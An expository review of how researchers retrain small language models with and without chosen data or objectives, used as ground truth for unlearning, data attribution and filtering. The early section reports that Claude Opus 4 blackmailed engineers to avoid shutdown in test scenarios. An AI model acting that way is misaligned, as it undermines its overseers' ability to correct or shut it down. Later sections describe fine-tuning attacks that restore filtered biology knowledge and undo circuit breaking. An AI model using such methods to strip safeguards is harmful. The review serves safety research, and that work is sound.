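# Retraining Small Models With and Without Data or Objectives as Ground Truth for Alignment Interventions

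## What a retrained model can tell alignment researchers

Researchers can learn what a piece of training data did to a language model by training the model again without that data and comparing the two. They can do the same for a training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. Two runs that should differ only in this respect form a with/without pair. The model trained from random weights without the data or objective is the retrained reference, and researchers use it to judge methods that seek the same answer with less computation. Retraining the largest models costs too much, so most of this work uses small ones.

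Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. They can use such comparisons to test, for example, whether text about misbehaving AI made a model misbehave. Language models train on much of the internet, which contains a great deal of this text, from novels about murderous computers to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its overseers.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down up to 96% of the time in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic mainly suspected either that the rewards in the last phase of training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, or that the model already had the tendency and that phase failed to discourage it. A scaled-down version of the last phase, run on a smaller model, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly, and Anthropic now thinks the earlier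 training is largely responsible.

The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) names science fiction as the most likely source of the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour. A larger set of such stories, together with documents about how Claude ought to behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

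These results fit the science-fiction explanation but don't establish it. Most of these experiments added training to models that had already been trained on internet text. If good stories lower the rate, then stories can change behaviour, but the original tendency may still have come from something else, such as thrillers in which a cornered human turns to blackmail. In that case, a model trained without any text about AI would blackmail too. Training such a model would test this directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so at a modest size in *Alignment Pretraining*, and removing most text about AI cut misaligned choices on their main test from 45% to 31%.

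### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor that prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually followed, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers usually report the average loss per token over a large amount of text.

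Training starts from random weights. The training program draws a small batch of text, computes the loss, works out which way to change each weight to reduce it, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats with the next batch. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. With another seed, the same recipe on the same data gives a somewhat different model. Even a fixed seed may not reproduce a run exactly, because parallel processors can finish their work in an unpredictable order (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Unlearning*). Two models can therefore have different weights even when they were trained on the same data, which makes it hard to identify the effect of the data by comparing a single pair.

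Developers train language models in stages, as Tice and colleagues did. Pretraining, the longest stage, used 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining added 50 billion more, mostly longer documents and higher-quality material, plus a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. This produced a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turned it into an assistant. The model first learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations, then learned from 270,000 pairs of answers to favour the better answer in each pair. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

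The imitation step used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the base model had already been trained on. Researchers much prefer to experiment with the late stages because they are so short, though late training can change behaviour out of proportion to its length.

### What a run costs

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derived the factor of six by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing the updates takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

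The rule is approximate and leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a more complete count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models and got 1.12 to 1.20 times the rule's figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only the active parameters. With that adjustment, the rule is still commonly used. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to pretraining and imitation. For reinforcement learning, the paper adds two predictions per token, one to generate the answer and one to evaluate it under a reference model, which brings the compute for each generated token to about 10N.

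Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens before post-training, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰. The ratio is about 190, and most of the error in the six-operation rule cancels out of it. Tice and colleagues report that one run took roughly 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At the same efficiency, the smaller run would take about 105 hours.

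Comparing models trained with and without a dataset or objective takes two training runs, or six with three seeds on each side. A group could make about thirty of these six-run comparisons at 1 billion parameters for the price of a single 6.9-billion-parameter run. Even a 6.9-billion-parameter model is small next to the models that companies sell.

### Cheap interventions and the origins of the standard

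Developers will not retrain a commercial model to settle one question about its data, so they need interventions that use little compute and change or predict a model's behaviour without full retraining.

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data, the forget set, while keeping what it learned from the rest, the retain set. The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) instead leave the weights unchanged and attach modules, about 0.01% of the model's size, that damp selected neurons when the forgotten material comes up. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, without changing the model. A developer can also change the data or objective only in a short, late stage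 of training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories, and hope that the result resembles a change made from the beginning.

Using any of these methods instead of retraining means making a claim about a model that nobody has trained. The idea of checking such claims by deleting data and retraining comes from statistics. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces leave-one-out retraining to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. The statistician fits a model to all n examples, fits it again without one of them, and takes the change in error on a test case as that example's influence. Doing this for every example requires fitting n + 1 models, which is easy for a regression on fifty points but infeasible for a large neural network.

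In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought into modern machine learning the question of what a model would predict if it had never been trained on a given point. Influence functions estimate the answer from the slope and curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Koh and Liang compared these estimates with actual leave-one-out retraining, and the two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For their neural network, though, they removed a point and continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps. This was a much weaker test than training from scratch, because the removed point had already influenced those weights.

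*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that in neural networks, influence functions often match retraining poorly but match the proximal Bregman response function much better. It proposed that function as an alternative to retraining as the gold standard. The alternative may well suit someone looking for mislabelled examples, but it is little help with the science-fiction question, which is about the model that would have existed without the text.

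Unlearning researchers have always used retraining as their standard of comparison. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) aimed to make systems run as if the deleted data had never existed, with retraining from scratch as the naive baseline. Retraining a detector of malicious JavaScript to remove one polluted sample took more than a day, while the paper's shortcut took less than a second.

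Bourtoule and colleagues made the definition exact, and because training is random, they stated it in terms of distributions. Unlearning succeeds when the distribution of models that could result from training with the data and then unlearning it is identical to the distribution that could result from never training on it. A resemblance between one unlearned model and one retrained model is far from enough to prove this. To make retraining faster, the researchers split the data among several separate models and retrained only the model that had seen the deleted example. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple task, but only 1.36 times faster on the large image collection ImageNet, where it also considerably reduced accuracy.

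*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) still describes exact retraining as the gold standard and as computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Small models are therefore the obvious compromise.

### Three inferences from a small model

A researcher might want to draw three conclusions from a small retrained reference model. These are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

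- Method agreement: at one model size, a cheap method gives the same result as retraining.
- Effect transfer: the effect of the data in small models predicts its effect in the target model, the large model about which the researcher wants a conclusion.
- Method transfer: a cheap method that agrees with retraining in small models still agrees with it in the target model.

Koh and Liang's digit classifier is evidence of method agreement but provides no evidence about larger models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) offer encouraging evidence of effect transfer in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on ten data sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally rose and fell with those of 760-million-parameter models trained with 175 times as much compute. At a 370-fold difference in compute, the match was poor on two of six tests. However,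 these experiments changed the training data wholesale and measured loss. It is harder to determine whether a small amount of text about AI changes a model's behavior in the same way at every size.

A method's accuracy has failed to carry over from one network to another in practice, even when both were tiny. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested influence functions on the classic iris flower data set. When they widened the network from 8 to 50 units, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining, again from finished weights, fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Anyone who had validated the method at width 8 would have overestimated its accuracy at width 50.

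Unlearning methods do not always work less well on larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models forgot about as well as smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) found mixed results for models that process both images and text. In the LLaVA-1.5 family, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters left accuracy on the forgotten people unchanged, but two other measures of what the models retained about them rose, from 12% to 22% and from 13% to 31%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model retained the least, but its accuracy on people it should have remembered dropped to 64%. Both studies measure a trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, which is not quite the same as measuring agreement with a retrained model. Still, they give little reason to assume that a method's performance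 at one size will carry over to another.

An invented example separates the inferences. Suppose that a researcher measures how often a model gives misaligned answers, with these results:

| Model | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the text about AI | 40% | 40% |
| Retrained without the text | 30% | 30% |
| Trained with the text, then unlearned | 30% | 38% |

In the small model, unlearning matches the retrained reference exactly, so method agreement holds. Training on the text adds ten points at both sizes, so effect transfer also holds. But in the large model, unlearning removes only two of the ten points, so method transfer fails. This could have an ordinary cause, such as the unlearning method editing a fixed number of layers while the large model stores what it learned from the text across many more. Effect transfer concerns models trained with and without the text, and the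 unlearned model is neither, so even a perfect record of predicting data effects would not show that the unlearning method works.

Effect transfer can still help expose the failure. If the small runs predict a fall of ten points, the researcher should expect about 30% from a large retrained model, and can see that 38% is too high without retraining the large model. This check depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and it covers only behaviours that someone measured at both sizes. A model could also score the expected 30% while its weights still contain the forgotten material, which a little more training could bring back.

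## Deciding which counterfactual to train

All of these inferences start from a retrained reference model. To train one "without the data," researchers must decide which texts count as the data, what replaces them, when in training the model would have seen them, and what training follows. Different choices produce different models and sometimes opposite conclusions.

Let D be the full training corpus and D′ the corpus for the run without the data. Let Y(D, s) be the outcome a researcher measures on a model trained on D with seed s, such as its percentage of misaligned answers. The effect of the data is then

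effect = average over s of Y(D, s) − average over s of Y(D′, s)

for a stated model size, recipe and course of later training. The recipe includes the architecture, the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the data. In Tice and colleagues' comparison the effect was 14 percentage points, a figure that belongs to 6.9-billion-parameter models trained their way.

*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on data attribution, applied this definition to single examples. For each of 50 seeds, the experiment trained one copy of GPT-2 small on 1,024 stretches of text and 50 more copies that each lacked a different stretch, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all 51 models shared the same initial weights and batch order.

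Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that averaging over seeds gives the expected effect for a training recipe, which may differ from the effect in a particular run. An average could estimate how science fiction affects models trained like Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 4 itself may have been atypical. Lesci and colleagues instead estimate effects within a single run by measuring how much better the model predicts a batch of text after training on it, then subtracting the improvement on held-out text over the same steps. This method needs no second model, but it only measures how training on a text affects the prediction of that same text, so it cannot show whether the text made the model more willing to blackmail anyone.

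An average can also hide a change in spread. Suppose that every model trained without some text gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, while half of those trained with it do so 10% of the time and half 70%. The effect as defined is zero, yet the text has made the outcome much less predictable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) reports a milder case in a small regression problem, where removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. The paper proposes comparing whole distributions of outcomes. Three seeds per condition are too few to do that well, but reporting each seed's result along with the average requires no extra training.

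### Which texts are the data

To remove stories about AI turning on its makers, a researcher could remove fifty listed novels or every passage in the corpus that shows such behaviour. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that the literature has confused these two aims. It calls removing the influence of listed examples "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for removing the behaviour that the examples represent. Each aim has its own retrained reference model. A model retrained without the fifty novels may behave just like the original, because it still learns the same plot from film reviews and forum posts. In that case, a method that leaves the original model unchanged would count as perfect untraining even though it removed none of the behaviour.

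The difference matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only a partial list. They also accept that some abilities have no natural set of examples to remove, such as edge detection in images, which a model can learn from almost any picture. The ability to deceive may well have the same problem, since a model could learn it from history, poker manuals and most novels.

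Alignment questions usually concern a whole behaviour, so answering them requires finding all the relevant text, but filters miss some of it. *DETER* (2026) reports that its classifier for medical documents, set to the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms, would leave 15% of them in the corpus. This matters because a model's loss on a subject falls quickly when even a few documents about it remain. A looser threshold catches more medical documents, but also more text about other subjects. *DETER* removed the highest-scoring documents, which made up 20% of the corpus.

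Filters can also work on smaller units than documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) hid between 3% and 50% of individual tokens. At the same loss on the medical text the model was meant not to learn, hiding tokens harmed performance on other text less than removing whole documents did. The counterfactual is slightly odd, because the model has read the page around a medical passage but not the passage itself.

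Even exact deletion may not remove the behaviour. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collected passages that a model could recite, deleted every training sequence that shared a run of n tokens with them, and trained new models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. The new models still completed some of the passages word for word, either because shorter fragments had survived the filter or because the passages were predictable enough to guess. For those passages, training on the deleted text had no effect on recitation, however often they appeared in the original training data.

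### Delete, repeat or substitute

Suppose the corpus has 100 billion tokens and the researcher has chosen 1 billion to remove. The run with the data makes one pass over all 100 billion. The run without that 1 billion could be set up in at least three ways.

| Design | Training text for the run without the data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 99 billion retained tokens, each read once | What if the developer had simply left the text out? |
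| Repeat | The same 99 billion, with 1 billion of them read twice | What does the text do that more of the ordinary corpus would not? |
| Substitute | The same 99 billion, plus 1 billion from a related field | What does the text do that similar text would not? |

Deleting the text is the most literal way to train without it, but it also shortens training by 1%. That hardly matters here. If the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data shrinks with, say, the 0.3 power of the token count, then 1% less data raises that part by 0.3%. Removing 20% of the corpus would raise it by about 7%, and the weaker model may score differently on a misalignment test just because it follows the questions less well. A researcher could mistake this for an effect of the content.

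Repeating data restores the length of the run. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compared repeated tokens with fresh ones over a range of model sizes, amounts of data and numbers of passes. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so the repeat design gives the model the equivalent of 99.87 to 100.02 billion fresh tokens. The difference from 100 billion is small enough to ignore in this example. Further passes are worth less. The paper's fitted formula puts a repeated token at half the value of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, that is about eight passes.

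Those figures describe repeating a whole dataset, so they don't cover a researcher who fills the gap by showing a selected 50 million tokens twenty more times. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss rose again when a subject was repeated too often, although earlier formulas had predicted it would level off. It is safer to draw the repeated documents at random from everything retained.

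Researchers who do both the delete run and the repeat run can separate the effect of the text's content from that of the amount of training. If the misalignment rate is 40% in the full run, 30% in the delete run and 32% in the repeat run, two of the ten points between the full and delete runs come from the extra training steps, and eight come from having this text instead of additional ordinary text.

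Substitution tests something narrower, and the result depends heavily on the substitute. Replacing stories about treacherous AI with stories about treacherous people would test whether it matters that the villain is a machine. If the replacements were stories about trustworthy AI, the measured difference would combine the harm of the old text with the benefit of the new, and a single pair of models could not separate the two effects.

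Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) show in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* how much the replacement for harmful text can matter. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain the danger, and they turned the worst pages into examples of refusing a request. They also trained a model on safe text alone, which amounts to deleting the harmful text. With ordinary sampling, that model produced harmful completions more often than any of the models trained on the new material. The comparison suggests that what a model reads about harmful subjects matters a good deal, whereas the deletion experiment alone might have suggested that harmful text does little damage, or even some good.

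The delete or repeat design suits a developer deciding whether to filter a corpus, because filtering would do one or the other. Substituting other text is often more informative for explaining where a behaviour came from. When the removed share is small, repetition seems the best default, since it changes the least besides the text itself.

### Adding data and removing it

Adding text to a model takes less compute than retraining without it, but the two effects are the same size only if each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the corpus. The first examples of something often have the largest effect. Suppose the misalignment rate is 30% with no stories about treacherous AI, 38% with 10 million tokens of them and 40% with 1 billion. Adding 10 million tokens to a clean corpus raises the rate by eight points. Removing 10 million from the full billion would change almost nothing,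 because the remaining 990 million have nearly the same effect as the full set.

For the same reason, a leaky filter changes a model's behavior less than the share of target data it removes would suggest. In this example, a filter that caught 99% of the stories would lower the rate by only two points, and a researcher might conclude that the stories had hardly mattered.

Researchers also tend to add text late, to a finished model, whereas the text they remove was usually scattered throughout pretraining. They sometimes combine several additions and removals in one run, which saves considerable money. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) did so with a 1-billion-parameter model, and one of its experiments removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages. In a combined run, each comparison holds only when the other changes are also present, so researchers have to argue that the experiments do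 not interfere with one another.

### When the model sees the data

Lesci and colleagues applied their single-run method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. By the end of the first pass through the corpus, the models had lost much of what they had memorised from individual passages, and they retained the most recent passages best. Lesci and colleagues suspect this is because the learning rate falls during training, so text seen late is overwritten less. If a corpus is shuffled, averaging over seeds evens out the effect of position, because the text lands in a different place in each run. Text that belongs to a stage such as midtraining always comes late, so the effect of training on it includes the effect of its position.

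Timing affects behaviour as well as memory. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced their rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got this data after 20% or 60% of training. Introducing it at the start worked best when they instead used a search procedure that drops continuations when the model predicts that a "harmful content" tag, which it learned in pretraining, will come next.

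Runs that started the new text later also included less of it. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of text. This doesn't quite follow, since the same pattern would appear if safety peaked at an intermediate amount. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require runs that use the same amount of text at different times.

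### Retrain equivalence

Order is especially awkward for unlearning, because whoever applies the method often has only the finished model and no record of its training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether a method can match the retrained reference without that record. Their definition compares the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models on m test inputs:

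d = (1/m) × Σ ‖prediction of unlearned model − prediction of retrained model‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if d is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. Yu and colleagues consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to change the loss.

They prove their result for linear regression with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B. Each stage chooses the weights θ that minimise

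‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the labels and θ_prev the weights from the previous stage. The first term fits the new data, and the second, known as a ridge penalty, keeps the weights near their old values. Training on A and then B almost always gives different weights from training on B and then A, because each stage pulls the model towards its own data and the last pull is the freshest.

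Gradient ascent now tries to remove a forget set of k examples with inputs X_U, using step size η. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps it is

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U)^t Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix. Each step pushes a prediction away from its label by an amount proportional to the current error. The two models start with different errors, so they receive different pushes, and subtracting one update from the other cancels the labels and leaves only the gap. Ordinary training on the same examples would shrink that gap. Ascent reverses the sign, so the gap grows by a constant factor at every step in each direction that the forget set affects, and stays the same in all the others.

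A model with a single weight, whose prediction always equals that weight, illustrates this. The retained example has label 4 and the forget example has label 8. With μ = 1, each stage moves the weight halfway towards the label. Starting from zero, the retrained reference is trained only on the retained example and ends at 2. A model trained on the forget example last ends at 5, and one trained on it first ends at 4. With η = 0.05, each step of ascent then increases the weight's distance from 8 by 10%.

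| Steps of ascent | Forget example last | Forget example first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 1.95 |
| 20 | −12.18 | −18.91 | 6.73 |

The model that saw the forget example first comes closest to 2 after four steps, and the other model after seven, so no single number of steps suits both. Someone who knew the order could stop each model at the right step. With many weights, though, even that will usually miss the reference, because ascent never moves the model along some of the directions in which they differ. The theorem generalizes this: two models that are both within ε of one reference can be at most 4ε apart, but the gap between the two models eventually grows past any such limit.

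Yu and colleagues then looked for the same divergence in language models. They took five Llama and Qwen base models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. Yu and colleagues placed them first, second, third or last in the training order and kept the other three datasets in the same sequence, which gave 20 models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model: gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

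The orderings diverged within a few steps. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed between orderings by 24 to 44 percentage points in the 13- and 14-billion-parameter models, and by 6 to 21 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. Under gradient ascent, the average log probability of a refusal in the 8-billion-parameter model fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last.

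The one-weight model shows the same pattern, since a recently fitted example has a small error and therefore gives ascent only a small gradient. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the Llama models, a pair of orderings began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged.

Training order also affected whether unlearning one phrasing of an answer weakened another. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two phrasings of an unsafe answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then had it unlearn one of the unsafe phrasings. That phrasing became less likely in every order, but the other unsafe phrasing did so only in the two orders that taught the unlearned phrasing first.

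Yu and colleagues never retrained a reference model, so their experiments show that the unlearned models differ from one another but not how far each is from the target. They report several seeds only for the smallest Qwen model, and they fine-tuned small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. An important strength of the design is that a single reference serves all four models, because removing the refusals always leaves the same three stages in the same order. If the order of the retained stages had also varied, each history would have had its own reference, and one method's failure to bring all four models to the same point would count less against it.

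Yu and colleagues call retrain equivalence an ill-posed target for local unlearning, although the reference itself is well defined once the training order is specified. Their result rules out a method that uses only the forget set and not the training order, yet always matches the reference. The theorem does not cover methods that also use retained data, such as the one by Prenkaj and colleagues, which trains its modules to stay open on retained text. It also does not cover methods that prepare for removal during training, such as Bourtoule and colleagues' separate models or the suppression of chosen material during pretraining in *DETER*. The theorem leaves open whether any of these methods succeeds.

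*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that unlearning from the forget set alone can fail even when training has a single stage. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen produces the same model, "3", from a dataset with positive examples at 3 and 5 as from one with positive examples at 3 and 8. Retraining without the 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it can't get both right.

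The missing information has to come from retained data, records of the training run, or a model that memorised more than it needed. Large language models memorise a great deal, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use what they memorise. Their result and that of Yu and colleagues concern guarantees that hold in every case. A local method may still match the reference for one dataset and order, but that match is weak evidence about another order.

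### What to write down before training

With this many reasonable counterfactuals, a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can often find the effect they expected. From Sam and colleagues' models alone, one could report that safety data should start immediately or that it should wait, depending on the sampling method. It is better to fix five things in writing before the first run. For the science-fiction question they might look like this:

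- Data: every document that a named classifier scores above a stated threshold as showing an AI acting against people, with an estimate from hand-checked samples of how much the classifier misses.
- Replacement: randomly chosen retained documents, each repeated once, to restore the original token count. If money allows, a second version uses stories about treacherous humans.
- Order: the replacements take the positions of the removed documents, and everything else arrives in the same order in both runs of a pair.
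- Stage: the text leaves both pretraining and midtraining, and all models then receive identical post-training. Removing it from fine-tuning alone could not reveal a tendency that the base model already had.
- Outcome: the rate of blackmail in a fixed set of scenarios, with a stated sampling method, measured before and after post-training and reported for every seed.

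## Building the two runs

After planning the experiment, researchers have to find the text, remove it, replace it with other text and train both models. An error at any of these steps can look like an effect of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure in unusual detail. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals, so it may be safer to release a model that never learned the dangerous material. The same procedure would work for text about misbehaving AI.

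### Finding the text

All the models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included a lot of science so that the unfiltered model would do well on their biology test. This is worth copying, because if the model trained with the data barely shows the behaviour being studied, removing the data can't reduce it much.

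The first stage of the filter was a keyword list. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on risky topics and discarded those that had little to do with biological risk, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

In the second stage, a small text classifier, ModernBERT, checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so the classifier might have recognised dangerous biology only in text that resembled a journal article. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, articles and exams, and label about 75,000 web pages.

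The "strong" filter removed everything that the keywords flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it removed only what the classifier confirmed, 4.96% of documents. Even the most thorough version, which used the classifier in both stages, added only 0.83% to a training run's computation. Each run took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips. It used 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, mainly because it recomputed some intermediate results to save memory.

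### Keeping the runs the same length

The filtered models were also trained on 550 billion tokens, which took slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. If the removed documents were of average length, about 9% of the retained pretraining text was repeated. The true share is probably higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. Based on the value of second-pass tokens reported in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, repeating 9% is equivalent to losing at most about 1% of the training data.

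For midtraining under the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. The weakly filtered model therefore combines two of the designs described earlier, repetition in pretraining and substitution in midtraining.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic with a simpler solution. The researchers started with more text than they needed and drew from it until the filtered dataset had as many examples as the unfiltered one. The model trained without the removed data is therefore trained on new ordinary text in its place. When spare text is available, this seems better than repeating text.

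Making the two runs equally long also keeps their learning rates the same. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and most training programs lower it gradually towards the last step. If one run is shorter, its learning rate either falls faster or is still high when the run stops. Both differences change the final model for reasons unrelated to the content of the text.

### Testing for knowledge

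O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing much biology.

To find the questions with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the answer options. Each model got at least half of the questions right. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, about a third of the total, and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. They also ran a cloze test, which gives the model the question without the list of options. They computed the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

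| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models scored close to chance. On multiple choice, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because some shortcuts remained.

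Excluding the shortcut questions may also have removed some questions that test real knowledge. The strong filter cut accuracy on the shortcut questions from 73% to 49%, a much larger fall than on the robust ones. If the shortcuts relied only on answer length or phrasing, a filter for biology text should hardly have affected accuracy. Some shortcuts probably depended on knowing enough biology to recognise an implausible option.

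The filter might also have removed biology exams and left the model less familiar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, excluding any that the keyword list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions. The gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

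Smaller differences are hard to interpret because there is only one model for each filter setting. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the weakly filtered model scored 54%. The unfiltered model scored 47% in the comparison of filters but 52% in the check on multiple-choice training, so it is unclear whether the filter improved this ability.

### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore what they had removed. They fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 papers on risky topics, including papers that the test's authors had used to write the questions. This fine-tuning attack ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected after training by circuit breaking. This method trains small add-on matrices to scramble a model's activations on dangerous text while leaving them unchanged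 on harmless text.

Before any attack, the two approaches did about equally well, with circuit breaking giving lower scores on multiple choice and filtering giving lower scores on the cloze test. But the researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

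Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. By analogy, a model trained without stories about treacherous AI might still act one out if the prompt supplied it.

The measure also affects how durable the ignorance looks. In *DETER*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The longest attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' models used about 3,000 times as much text. The subjects and model sizes differ, but the measure probably matters more. A model can predict medical prose better as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style, long before it can answer an expert's questions.

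O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information, hoping it would protect a model better than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, and the other was full of misplaced high-school cell biology. Mixing these documents into midtraining slightly slowed the filtered models' learning from fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests it did not help and often raised the models' scores.

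The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced scattered errors instead of a consistent false belief. Either way, the substitute design carries a risk, because replacement text can teach a model something about the removed subject even when every fact in it is wrong.

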